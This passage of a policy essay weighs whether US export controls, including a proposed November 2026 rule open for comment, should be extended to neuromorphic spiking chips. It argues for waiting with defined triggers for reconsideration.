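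Chip designers respond quickly to gaps in a rule. CSIS reports that after Nvidia redesigned its GPUs to meet the 2022 limits, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that if they did this again, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Officials had taken about a year to control the A800, one of the redesigned GPUs. They took even longer to replace CTP, although computers changed a great deal while it was in use.

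The November 2026 rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. It would take nearly 2,000 machines like Hala Point to reach the rule's data-centre threshold, and even then they would not count because each chip scores too low. Commenters could ask officials to address machines built from many low-scoring chips, which would matter for ordinary processors as well as spiking ones.

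The case for waiting is stronger when the proposal is a new threshold based on sparsity, model speed or memory. Nobody has shown that a machine made of spiking chips can match a modern GPU server on a capable language model. Developers still train the largest spiking models on GPUs, which TPP measures well, and a buyer can more easily stay below the thresholds with ordinary chips. Officials also cannot know whether a successful future design would use binary spikes, graded spikes or analogue memory, so a detailed formula written today might measure the wrong thing.

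A broad control on spiking chips could do harm. CSET warned that restricting CPUs might cut American companies' revenue and encourage Chinese customers to switch to domestic designs. Spiking chips have a much smaller market than CPUs, and most of their practical uses are in sensors and other low-power devices. Strict rules could make it harder to sell those products and share research chips while doing little to limit access to large AI models.

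Waiting would be less risky if officials decided in advance what would make them reconsider. One useful trigger would be a public demonstration that spiking chips can run a language model with several billion parameters at a speed, cost and accuracy similar to a GPU server's. Another would be large sales of a spiking chip that has several hundred megabytes of memory and is meant for data centres. Officials could watch for both without setting a new limit that covers cameras and hearing aids.
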